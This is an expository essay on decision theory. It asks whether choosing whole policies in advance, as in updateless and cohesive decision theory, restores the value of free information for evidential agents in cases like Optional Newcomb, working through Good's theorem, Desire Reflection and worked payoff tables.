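# Does choosing whole policies in advance restore the value of free information?

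## Why would an evidential agent pay not to know something?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. On the standard account, the agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an act ranks high when it is a sign of good outcomes. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the agent cannot influence and evaluates an act only by its expected effects.

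An agent that follows EDT will sometimes turn down free information, or even pay to avoid it. Information is free when the agent could observe it before choosing, without giving up money, time or other opportunities. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that nobody has a reason to refuse such an observation, but the proof does not cover EDT. The intuition behind his result is that an agent can always carry on as if it had seen nothing. Critics count the refusal against EDT. Others blame updating, the practice of conditioning on what one has seen and then choosing afresh. They point out that an agent that chose a whole policy beforehand (a rule assigning an act to every observation it might make) could plan to ignore the observation. Judging between these two diagnoses requires seeing how Good's proof works and which step fails for an agent that follows EDT.

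### EDT, CDT and Newcomb's problem

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a shared notation that isolates the disagreement. They divide each state of the world into factors K that lie upstream of the agent's act, which the act cannot affect, and factors C that lie downstream, which it can. Pr stands for the agent's credences, that is, its degrees of belief, and Pr(K | A) is its credence in K given that it performs A. The value of an act A is then:

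EDT: V(A) = Σᵢ Pr(Kᵢ | A) Σⱼ Pr(Cⱼ | Kᵢ, A) · u(Kᵢ, Cⱼ, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σᵢ Pr(Kᵢ) Σⱼ Pr(Cⱼ | Kᵢ, A) · u(Kᵢ, Cⱼ, A)

The formulas differ only in the first probability. An evidential agent weights the upstream factors by their probability given the act, while a causal agent uses their unconditional probability. In most everyday choices this makes no difference, because the act is not evidence about anything upstream of it.

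Evidential and causal agents choose differently in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already guessed the choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box and leaving it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility equals dollars. For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A causal agent uses the same credence q that the million is there when evaluating either choice. One box is then worth q × $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000 more, so it takes both whatever the value of q.

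David Lewis, a defender of CDT, complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", since its follower takes one box to get good news about facts it can't change. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the complaint but think that Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for it. Philosophers still dispute which choice is right in that problem, and followers of some other theories also take one box, for different reasons. An agent using functional decision theory, for example, asks what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure, and the predictor's guess depends on that procedure. Offers of free information test the complaint more directly, because there the agent literally decides whether to look.

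### Good's theorem

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer to act on probabilities based on more evidence. Others had reached much the same answer before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, alongside an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

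The proof itself is short. An agent must choose one of several acts and does not know which of several hypotheses H₁, H₂, … is true. Write uᵢⱼ for the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. An agent that chooses at once picks the act with the highest expected utility, so choosing at once is worth

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Now let the agent first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂, …, exactly one of which will occur. After seeing Eₖ it will choose the act that is best by its new credences P(Hᵢ | Eₖ). Beforehand it does not know which result it will see, so it averages over them, and looking first is worth

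Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

By Bayes's theorem, P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ). Let f(j, k) be Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ, the part of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from cases where Eₖ occurs. Looking first is then worth Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k), a sum of maxima. Choosing at once is worth maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k), the maximum of the sums, because the probabilities of the results add up to 1 under each hypothesis.

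Let A₀ be the best act without looking. For each result Eₖ, A₀ contributes at most as much as the act that contributes most. Adding over all the results shows that the sum of the maxima is at least A₀'s total, which is the maximum of the sums. It is strictly greater if the agent gives positive probability to a result that would make A₀ no longer optimal.

Ayer illustrated this with a bet on a horse called Eclipse, whose chances depend on whether the champion jockey rides him. The numbers here are invented. The agent can decline the bet or take it, gaining $6 if Eclipse wins and losing $4 if he does not. The champion rides with probability 0.5. Eclipse wins with probability 0.8 if the champion rides and 0.2 otherwise, so his overall probability of winning is 0.5. Each cell below gives f(j, k), the average payoff of the act in that case times the probability of the case.

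| | Champion rides | Champion does not ride | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | $2 | −$1 | $1 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Better of the two | $2 | $0 | $2 |

An agent that chooses without checking the jockey bets and expects $1. An agent that checks first bets only when the champion rides, and expects $2. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing without it, both judged before the observation. Here it is $1, all of which comes from the second column, where the informed agent declines a bet that the uninformed agent would have made.

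The qualification "judged beforehand" matters because true evidence can mislead. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units for sure, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7. If they learn that it is sunny or windy, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is in fact windy, they end up 2 units worse off than if they had learned nothing. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average over everything the person might learn. If the only other possible report is "rain", getting the report before choosing is worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8, about 9.3 units, against 8 for choosing without it.

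Savage summed up the idea behind the theorem in a sentence that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "In short, the person is free to ignore the observation." Any act available without looking is still available after looking, as the policy of doing that act whatever one sees, so looking can add policies but cannot remove any. In the proof, however, the agent chooses an act after each result, by its credences at that time, rather than choosing a whole policy in advance. Both procedures lead to the same acts for the agents that Savage and Good had in mind, but they can lead to different acts for an evidential agent.

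### What the proof assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out what the argument takes for granted:

- The agent maximises expected utility in Savage's sense. The weight on each state is the unconditional probability of that state, with no reference to the act under evaluation.
- The agent conditionalizes: after learning E, its credence in H equals its earlier P(H | E).
- It is certain beforehand that it will conditionalize and then choose the best act by its new credences. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Neither should expect to profit from looking.
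- The states are independent of what the agent does, and looking changes neither the relevant state nor what the later acts lead to. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and reports that it certainly is, since he lit it a little while ago to make sure.

Pettigrew also requires that what the agent learns be true and that the things it might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them holds in any possible situation.

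Since the 1980s several philosophers have asked which of these premises are necessary for the theorem. A weaker condition than conditionalization is enough. Skyrms proves a version in which the agent may learn in any way, even just by thinking, provided that it regards the coming change of mind as a genuine learning experience. Formally, its credence in a proposition, on the supposition that its later credence will be x, must be x. It follows that its present credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have later, which is all the proof requires. In the racing example the best act is worth the larger of 0 and 10p − 4 dollars, where p is the probability that Eclipse wins. Plotted against p, this value is flat up to 0.4 and then rises. Learning about the jockey moves p from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, which average 0.5. Because the graph bends upwards between those two points,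 the average of the values there ($0 and $4, so $2) is higher than the value at 0.5 ($1).

In a 1980 paper that Skyrms credits, Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz found that Good's theorem fails in EDT, Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory, where the value of an act depends on probabilities conditional on the act. Skyrms argues that the theorem holds in CDT if the observation is really free and tells the agent only about the state of the world. Maher (1990) adds the qualification that a causal agent may also refuse a free observation if it knows how it will choose later, though never if it can control its future choices.

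A more recent result suggests that the evidential failure depends little on the details of any one example. Some decision theories evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. As Pettigrew reports, Michael Nielsen proved in 2024 that the theorem holds for such a theory in every decision problem and for every finite partition only if the theory supposes acts by "imaging", which moves the probability of each possible world to the nearby worlds where the agent performs the act. EDT conditions on the act instead, so it cannot meet this requirement.

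### Optional Newcomb

The standard example adds an offer to Newcomb's problem. In Skyrms's version, the experimenter invites the agent to peek into the opaque box before choosing, and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this invitation. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, Optional Newcomb, the experimenters show the agent what is in the opaque box unless it pays them $1. The agent then takes either the opaque box or both boxes. The predictor is highly reliable about both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

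An evidential agent that updates on what it sees, and knows it will follow EDT at both points, can work out the case from the end backwards. Isaacs and Levinstein give the structure of the case and the $1 fee but no reliability figure, so the figures below are calculated using the 99% predictor assumed above.

If the agent looks in the opaque box and sees the million, taking both boxes gets it $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box gets it $1,000,000. If it sees that the box is empty, the amounts are $1,000 and nothing. It takes both boxes in either case, because it already knows the contents and its choice gives it no further evidence about them. If the agent doesn't look, it faces the original problem, in which the expected value is $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both, so it takes only the opaque box.

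At the first decision, the agent knows that if it looks, it will end up taking both boxes. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the predictor foresaw a two-box choice and left the opaque box empty.

| | Does not look | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent will take | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
| Probability that the million is there | 99% | 1% |
| Expected payoff before any fee | $990,000 | $11,000 |

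The value of information is $11,000 − $990,000 = −$979,000, so the agent would pay the $1, or any other fee below $979,000, to stay ignorant. The agent would pay something even if the predictor were much less reliable. With reliability r, the highest acceptable fee is 2,000,000r − 1,001,000 dollars, which is positive when r exceeds 50.05%. At 60%, the threshold in Skyrms's version of the story, the agent would pay up to $199,000.

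A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it would not pay a dollar to look or to avoid looking. Either way, it expects one of the boxes to be almost certainly empty.

In Optional Newcomb, the evidential agent pays to constrain its later self rather than to avoid bad news. The fee stops the later self from making a choice that the present self can already see is bad by its own standards. If the agent could look and also commit its later self to taking one box, it would do that and keep its dollar, but the case as described does not include that option. Isaacs and Levinstein regard Optional Newcomb as less damaging to EDT than a case of their own in which the agent pays to distort the signal even though nothing it does later depends on the information.

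Good's proof fails here when it averages over what the agent might see. Suppose the agent is sure that it will decline to look and will take one box, so its credence that the box is full is 0.99. Good's formula then values looking at 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, slightly more than the $990,000 from not looking. That cannot be the evidential value of looking, because the formula uses the probability that the box is full given that the agent will *not* look. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, points out that it is too quick to blame the proof's use of unconditional probabilities, because one can write EDT in Savage's format by choosing states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, such as "the prediction is accurate" and "the prediction is inaccurate".

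Schwarz rebuilds the proof with the right conditional probabilities and finds that an evidential agent needs two conditions before looking is sure to be at least as good as choosing at once. Each result must be just as probable given that the agent looks as it is given that the agent does not look and performs any particular act:

Cr(Eₖ | no look, Aⱼ) = Cr(Eₖ | look), for every act Aⱼ and result Eₖ.

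The second condition is that, given the result and the act, the outcome must be equally probable with and without a look. Optional Newcomb satisfies this condition, since the contents of the boxes and the agent's choice together determine the payoff. It violates the first condition, because the probability of an empty box is 1% given that the agent takes one box without looking, and 99% given that it looks.

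That jump from 1% to 99% depends entirely on what the agent will do after looking. Looking doesn't change the contents, and a predictor who expected the agent to look and then take one box would have put the money in. So the evidential agent's bad news comes from the third premise on Skyrms's list, that the agent knows it will choose the best act by its later credences. This is unexpected, because the same premise guarantees that Good's agents will make good use of the information.

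### Desire Reflection

Before looking, the agent in Optional Newcomb prefers taking one box to taking both, but it knows that after looking it will prefer taking both, whatever it sees. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational agent is never in this position merely because it expects to learn something, and that EDT is unsatisfactory because it allows this.

His principle has a model in the theory of belief. Belief Reflection requires that an agent's credence in a proposition now equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. Desire Reflection requires the same of desirability. If Des₁(X) is how desirable X is for the agent now, and Des₂(X) how desirable it will be at a later time, then

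Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)),

where E₁ is the agent's present expectation. The principle permits foreseeable changes of taste. As Arntzenius notes, one may prefer bananas today and know that one will prefer oranges tomorrow. What it forbids is preferring now to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning one will prefer to receive an orange for that same lunch. For his argument against EDT he needs only a weaker version, Weak Desire Reflection, which bans violations that arise from conditioning on evidence and nothing else.

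Arntzenius's first argument is about exploitation. A customer who will pay 10 cents today to change a future order from juice to coffee, and 10 cents tomorrow to change it back, loses 20 cents for nothing. Arntzenius admits that a customer who foresees this can decline the first trade, but he still finds the foreseen switch worrying. His second argument, for the weak version, is better. Suppose a friend who started with the same credences and utilities as you has since learned more, but is allowed to tell you only what to do. Surely you should follow the advice. Your later self is in the same position as this friend if it differs from you only in having updated on new information.

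He uses a small Newcomb problem to show that EDT violates the principle. Mary may take box A alone or boxes A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected her to take only A, and nothing otherwise. By EDT, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what the boxes contain before anyone acts on her choice. By then she is no longer completely sure what she typed. If A is empty, having taken both is worth $1 and having taken A alone is worth nothing. If A contains $10, having taken both is worth $11 and having taken A alone is worth $10. So she prefers taking A alone at first, but knows she will prefer having taken both once she sees the contents.

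An evidential agent may pay not to know something because her present conditional credences can differ from the average of her future ones. Let I₁, I₂, … be the things Mary might learn. Her present credence in an outcome O given an act A is Σₖ Cr(Iₖ | A) Cr(O | A, Iₖ). The average of her future credences in O given A is Σₖ Cr(Iₖ) Cr(O | A, Iₖ). The sums use different weights, so they can disagree whenever the act is evidence about what she will learn. Schwarz found the same gap in Good's proof. CDT avoids this gap because its weights are unconditional credences in the causal situations, which do obey Belief Reflection. Arntzenius shows that causal agents satisfy the weak principle for any information they could get before acting, provided that a causal situation and an act together fix the chances of every outcome.

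Schwarz thinks this is no objection to EDT. In *Desire Reflection* (2008) he replaces the Newcomb problem with a lottery. A ticket costs $1 and gives Mary a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she does not buy one, she still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning through a clerical error. Obviously she should buy a ticket. Later, when she has forgotten whether she did, she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, it would now be better news that she had not bought a ticket, because she would be a dollar richer. She could foresee all of this, and buying the ticket was still sensible. So, on Schwarz's view, rationality does not require following Arntzenius's principle.

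He instead defends the principle that the desirability of X, on the supposition that its later desirability will be x, should be x. Mary satisfies this principle in the lottery. Given that she does not buy a ticket and will later value not having bought one at $1,000, she must have won without a ticket, which is worth $1,000. A principle of this conditional form entails the averaging form that Arntzenius uses for credences but not for desirabilities, because the desirability of a proposition is not generally the average of its desirabilities conditional on each member of a partition, weighted by the members' unconditional probabilities.

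The lottery example refutes Desire Reflection if "desirability" means news value, the quantity that EDT maximises. The objection is weaker if desirability is read causally. Suppose Mary counts only the effects of her actions and is nearly sure that she bought a ticket. If she wins, she will conclude that she won because of the ticket. Without it she would almost certainly have got nothing, so she is glad she spent the dollar. Her causal ranking therefore does not reverse as her ranking by news value does.

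Schwarz himself moved towards this view in *Preference Reflection* (2021). He still rejects the principle for news value, but finds it highly plausible as a claim about which act is more choiceworthy. Under the principle, an agent that prefers A to B conditional on every possible answer to some question should also prefer A to B without the answer. EDT violates this in Newcomb's problem, where the question is what the opaque box contains. The best-known defence is a counterexample to the principle from Arif Ahmed, an advocate of EDT. A soldier can spend his money on armour, which would greatly improve his chance of surviving tomorrow's battle, or on drink. He should buy the armour. But if a time-traveller told him that he would die, the armour would be a waste of money, and if he learned that he would live, he would not need it. Ahmed argues that he should therefore buy the drink on either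 answer.

Schwarz is not persuaded by Ahmed's example. A soldier who hears that he will die and decides against armour should think it quite likely that he will be killed by a blow armour would have stopped, and it is hard to see how he could be content with his decision. Schwarz expects people to divide over the soldier exactly as they do over Newcomb's problem. That seems right, and it limits what either side can conclude from the dispute, since the example will probably convince only people who were already one-boxers, and accepting the principle without restriction means already accepting the case for taking both boxes.

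Whichever view of reflection is right, the agent's preference reverses, and this can keep it from carrying out the plan it likes best at the start. Schwarz describes an agent that registers a choice, learns the answer to the question, and may then change its choice for a small fee. If the agent violates the principle, the plan it likes best at the start is to choose A and never switch, but once it has the answer it will pay to switch to B. In Optional Newcomb, the corresponding plan is to look and take only the opaque box whatever is in it. The agent values this plan beforehand at $990,000, the same as not looking, but will abandon it as soon as it has looked.

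## How does choosing a policy make free information harmless?

The evidential agent in Optional Newcomb pays for ignorance only because it knows that it wouldn't stick to a plan to look and then take one box. An agent that chooses among whole plans and then carries out the best one has no such reason to pay. The same holds in any problem where looking by itself changes nothing, and the proof is even shorter than Good's.

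### The proof

Suppose an agent must choose an act, and may first make an observation with several possible results e. If it doesn't look, it chooses an act a. If it decides to look, it first chooses a policy π, which assigns an act π(e) to every result e. The constant policy const(a) prescribes a whatever the agent sees. Let V(no look, a) be the expected utility of doing a without looking, and V(look, π) the expected utility of looking and then following π. The agent calculates both using the credences it has before the observation.

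1. Looking and then doing a regardless is worth as much as doing a without looking: V(look, const(a)) = V(no look, a).
2. Each const(a) is one of the policies, so the best policy is worth at least as much as any const(a).
3. Therefore max_π V(look, π) ≥ maxₐ V(no look, a).

The value of information is the left side minus the right side, so it cannot be negative. It is positive whenever some policy that responds to the observation beats every constant policy. The racing example has four policies. Always betting is worth $1, always declining is worth nothing, betting only if the champion rides is worth $2, and betting only if he does not is worth −$1. The best policy is worth $1 more than the best constant policy, so the agent gains $1 by checking the jockey, as it did in Good's calculation.

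The three steps do not depend on how the agent calculates V, so the inequality holds both for an evidential agent, which conditions on the proposition that it looks and follows π, and for a causal agent, which considers only what following π would bring about. Good's theorem requires more, namely that acts and states are independent and that the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans, a condition *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls dynamic consistency. The policy-level proof does not assume independence, so it can cover Newcomb's problem.

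Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), describing information as a tool. Someone who expects a piece of information to be a lie can ignore it when deciding. The proof makes this precise for any observation, true or false, by including ignoring it among the available policies.

### The conditions

The first step is an assumption of neutrality. For every act a and outcome o, it requires that

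P(o | look, const(a)) = P(o | no look, a).

Neutrality can fail if looking takes money, time or effort, or if other people respond to the fact that the agent looked. The proof requires only that looking not make the agent's best act any worse, which is slightly weaker than full neutrality.

The agent must also be able to follow every constant policy after looking. Suppose a bookmaker shows the list of jockeys only to customers who agree to bet if the champion is absent and to decline otherwise. Looking then leaves the agent with a policy worth −$1, while betting without looking is worth $1, so it should pay up to $2 not to see the list. In a more ordinary case, a person knows that she could not carry on with her day as planned after reading a worrying letter.

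The agent must use the same prior for both sides of the comparison. If it learns that the champion is not riding Eclipse, it declines a bet that had an expected gain of $1 before it looked, but looking has not cost it $1.

This condition can be relaxed for agents that have no single prior, provided they score acts and policies in the same way. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) considers decision makers, such as health authorities, whose evidence is compatible with several priors. One rule ranks each policy by its lowest expected payoff across those priors. Iskandar defines the value of information under a rule as the best score of any available policy minus the best score of any constant policy. If the available policies include the constant ones, this difference cannot be negative, whatever the rule.

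Finally, the agent must carry out the policy. V(look, π) is the value of looking and then following π, so an agent that looks and then does something else gets the value of whichever policy matches its behaviour. The updating agent in Optional Newcomb must therefore judge looking by the policy of taking both boxes. Whether an agent can do better depends on its ability to commit to a policy, which the proof does not address.

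### Where the updating agent goes wrong

The value of a policy can be divided up by what the agent sees. Leaving the look itself understood, it is

V(π) = Σₑ P(e | π) · V(π(e) | e, π).

P(e | π) is the prior probability of seeing e if the agent follows π. The other factor is the expected utility of the act that π prescribes for e, given that the agent sees e and follows π. This is an identity of probability theory, and both updating and updateless agents can accept it.

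An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest total. An updating agent waits until it has seen e, then picks the act with the highest expected utility given e. It therefore maximises the second factor separately for each e and ignores how its way of choosing bears on P(e | π).

Often this makes no difference. Suppose P(e | π) is the same for all policies, and the value of an act after seeing e does not depend on what the policy prescribes for other observations. The total is then Σₑ P(e) · V(π(e) | e). Each term involves only one of the agent's choices, so choosing the best act for each e gives the best policy. That policy's value is the sum of maxima that Good used for the value of looking first, so his updating agents lose nothing by waiting to choose until they have seen e.

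In Optional Newcomb, P(e | π) depends heavily on the policy. Here are the two constant policies, with the 99% predictor assumed earlier.

| Policy after looking | Chance of seeing it full | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever it sees | 99% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes whatever it sees | 1% | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes adds $1,000 to the payoff whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the updating agent takes both. But a policy of taking both also lowers the probability that the opaque box is full by 98 percentage points, which reduces the expected payoff by $980,000. The net loss is $979,000, the same amount the evidential agent would have paid to stay ignorant.

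An updating agent can incur this loss without miscalculating, because the loss appears only when one compares policies from the standpoint of the prior. From that standpoint, the updating agent cannot do better than the updateless agent, because "do whatever updating would recommend" is itself a policy, which the updateless agent will follow whenever it is best.

### Optional Newcomb at the level of policies

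The proof applies to Optional Newcomb if looking is neutral there, and looking is neutral if the predictor is equally accurate about agents that look and agents that don't. The chance that the box is empty is then 1% whether the agent takes one box without looking or looks and follows the policy "one box whatever I see".

Schwarz's condition on Good's theorem failed in this case because it conditions only on the look. Conditioning on the policy as well removes the jump from 1% to 99%.

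So looking and taking one box regardless is worth $990,000, the same as not looking, and the updateless agent will not pay even $1 to avoid seeing the contents. It may do better with a policy that responds to what it sees, such as "one box if full, both if empty". The value of that policy depends on exactly what the predictor is predicting.

Isaacs and Levinstein's description does not settle this. In their version, the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will end up taking only that box. Suppose an agent takes only that box if it sees the money and both boxes if it doesn't. If the predictor expects one box, it fills the box, and the agent sees the money and takes one. If it expects both, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both. Either prediction comes true, so we can't infer from the predictor's accuracy which one it will make. An agent with the opposite policy,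 both if full and one if empty, makes any prediction false, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about it.

One way to remove the ambiguity is to let the predictor fill the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take one box *on seeing it full*. For agents that don't look, the original rule stays in force. Suppose again that the relevant prediction is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. With "one box if full, both if empty", the agent finds the million with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes the $1,000 from the transparent box. The policy is worth

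0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010,

which is $10 more than not looking. The extra $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor has made a mistake. An agent that hasn't looked takes an empty box and gets nothing, while an agent that has looked can see the mistake and take the $1,000. Doing so doesn't reduce its chance of finding the million, because this predictor's rule takes no account of what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. With a predictor of reliability r, looking gains 1,000 × (1 − r) dollars, which falls to zero if the predictor is perfect.

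The answer changes if the predictor uses a different rule. It might instead consider what the agent would do on seeing the box empty, or fill the box only if it predicts one-boxing in both cases. The table shows each policy's value under the three rules, assuming the predictor is 99% accurate about whatever the rule requires it to predict.

| Policy after looking | Filled if it predicts one-boxing on seeing it full | Filled if it predicts one-boxing on seeing it empty | Filled if it predicts one-boxing in both cases |
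|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever it sees | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |
| Both boxes whatever it sees | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Value of information | $10 | $990 | $0 |

The best policy changes from column to column, and a policy that is best under one rule can be nearly worthless under another. The top row stays the same because an agent that takes one box in every case gives the predictor only one thing to predict. The proof relies only on that row, so the prediction rule affects how much the updateless agent gains by looking, but looking can't harm it under any of these rules.

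In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) handles the ambiguity differently in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He excludes agents whose dispositions would make correct prediction impossible. If an agent's dispositions would make either prediction come true, he assumes the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. The policy "one box if full, both if empty" then earns about $1,000, while taking one box regardless still earns about $1,000,000.

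### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the idea of acting on the best policy even after seeing which case has occurred. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The online *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that it does not yet use the name UDT. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. Earlier that year, Nesov had introduced counterfactual mugging, which became a standard test case for the theory.

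Dai describes the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is a program, or one of several possible programs, that contains S. For each possible output, S works out how those programs would run if it returned that output on input X, and it picks the output with the best expected result. It never conditions on having received X. S can leave a program out of the comparison if its output for X doesn't affect that program, but it does not set the program's probability to zero.

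His version of counterfactual mugging shows what this changes. The agent has $100, and a coin is flipped. On heads, the agent can hand over the $100 or keep it. On tails, it receives $10,000 if Omega, a hypothetical and very reliable predictor, expected it to pay on heads. If Omega is always right, an agent that pays on heads ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. Dai's algorithm pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse once they face the request, though both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

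Here the updating agent overlooks a different part of the formula for V(π). The payoff after tails depends on what the policy prescribes for heads, and an agent that considers only the case it is in misses this. The policy doesn't affect what the agent will see, because the probability of heads is one half under every policy.

An updateless algorithm can still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm gives the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The policy with the best average score is to give the proportion of red balls among those still in the urn, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated on each draw would give the same forecasts. Choosing late and choosing in advance agree here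 because the draws do not depend on the algorithm's policy.

Dai's original version still chooses one output at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the difference between this version, UDT1, and Dai's revision of February 2010, UDT1.1. Let E be a complete history of all the programs, and U(E) its utility. On receiving X, UDT1 picks the output Y that maximises

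EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be the history if the algorithm returned Y on input X. UDT1.1 compares complete mappings f from inputs to outputs, picks the one that maximises

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

and returns f(X). A mapping from inputs to outputs is a policy, so only UDT1.1 fits the proof above exactly.

The last column of the table of prediction rules shows why the revision matters. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it expects one-boxing in both cases, and UDT1 believes it would take both boxes if it saw the box empty. When UDT1 sees the box full, it compares $11,000 for taking both boxes with $10,990 for taking one, and takes both. Similarly, if it sees the box empty and believes it would take both on seeing it full, it compares $11,000 with $10,010 and takes both. Each output is the best response to the other, but together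 they are worth $979,000 less than taking one box in both cases. UDT1 could also take one box in both cases, since that pair of outputs is stable too. But only UDT1.1 compares the two pairs directly, so only UDT1.1 is sure to find the better one.

McAllister's formulas do not specify how the algorithm arrives at M, which Dai calls its "mathematical intuition", or whether M should be an evidential conditional probability. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) discuss selecting policies and reasoning about the logical consequences of an algorithm's output as two separate insights. An updateless evidential agent adopts only the first, assessing policies with ordinary conditional probabilities, as in the calculations for Optional Newcomb.

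### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham came to a similar rule from a debate about binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a course of action. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that a decision theory is not to blame for a bad result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham replies that letting an agent bind itself changes the problem, so it doesn't show how well the theory handles the original one. Their defense might still work if every theory led agents who cannot bind themselves to the same bad results, but he constructs one that does not.

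He calls it cohesive decision theory, and it tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. A comprehensive strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's credences, its utilities and the acts available to it. The cohesive expected utility of s is

CoEU(s) = Σ_w ic(w : s) · iu(w).

Here w ranges over possible worlds, iu(w) is the initial utility of w, and ic(w : s) is the initial credence in w on the supposition that the agent follows s. The theory is evidential if the supposition works by conditioning and causal if it works by imaging. In either case, the agent should do what the best strategy prescribes for its current problem.

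Isaacs and Levinstein explain the theory as following a plan made at the start of life, before anyone has made a prediction. But Meacham observes that if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, even a causal agent that could bind itself would take both boxes, since binding could no longer affect the prediction. The evidential version takes one box whether the prediction came before or after the agent's birth, and also takes one box when it can see the money.

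Cohesive agents need no willpower, foresight or earlier promise, because they apply the rule afresh to each problem. They can also use what they have learned, because current credences are part of each decision problem and a strategy can prescribe different acts to agents who have seen different things. The agent still ranks the strategies from a fixed standpoint. Some philosophers objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by those credences, they are assuming the theory they are supposed to defend. Their objection is therefore not an independent argument for the standard theory, though someone who finds that theory more intuitive may be unmoved by his reply.

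It is less clear what the initial credences are. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the agent's first credences in life. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, and mentions the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation as another possibility. He gives a second formula for agents who are unsure what their initial credences were. It uses their current utilities and averages over the initial credences they might have had.

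Cohesive decision theory ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them, which can differ from how good it would be to try. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Under the theory, she should go and not drink, because that is the best strategy, even though she will probably fail. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive consequences. The example also shows what goes wrong when an agent compares policies without considering whether it will carry them out.

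### Two evidential rules for sequences of choices

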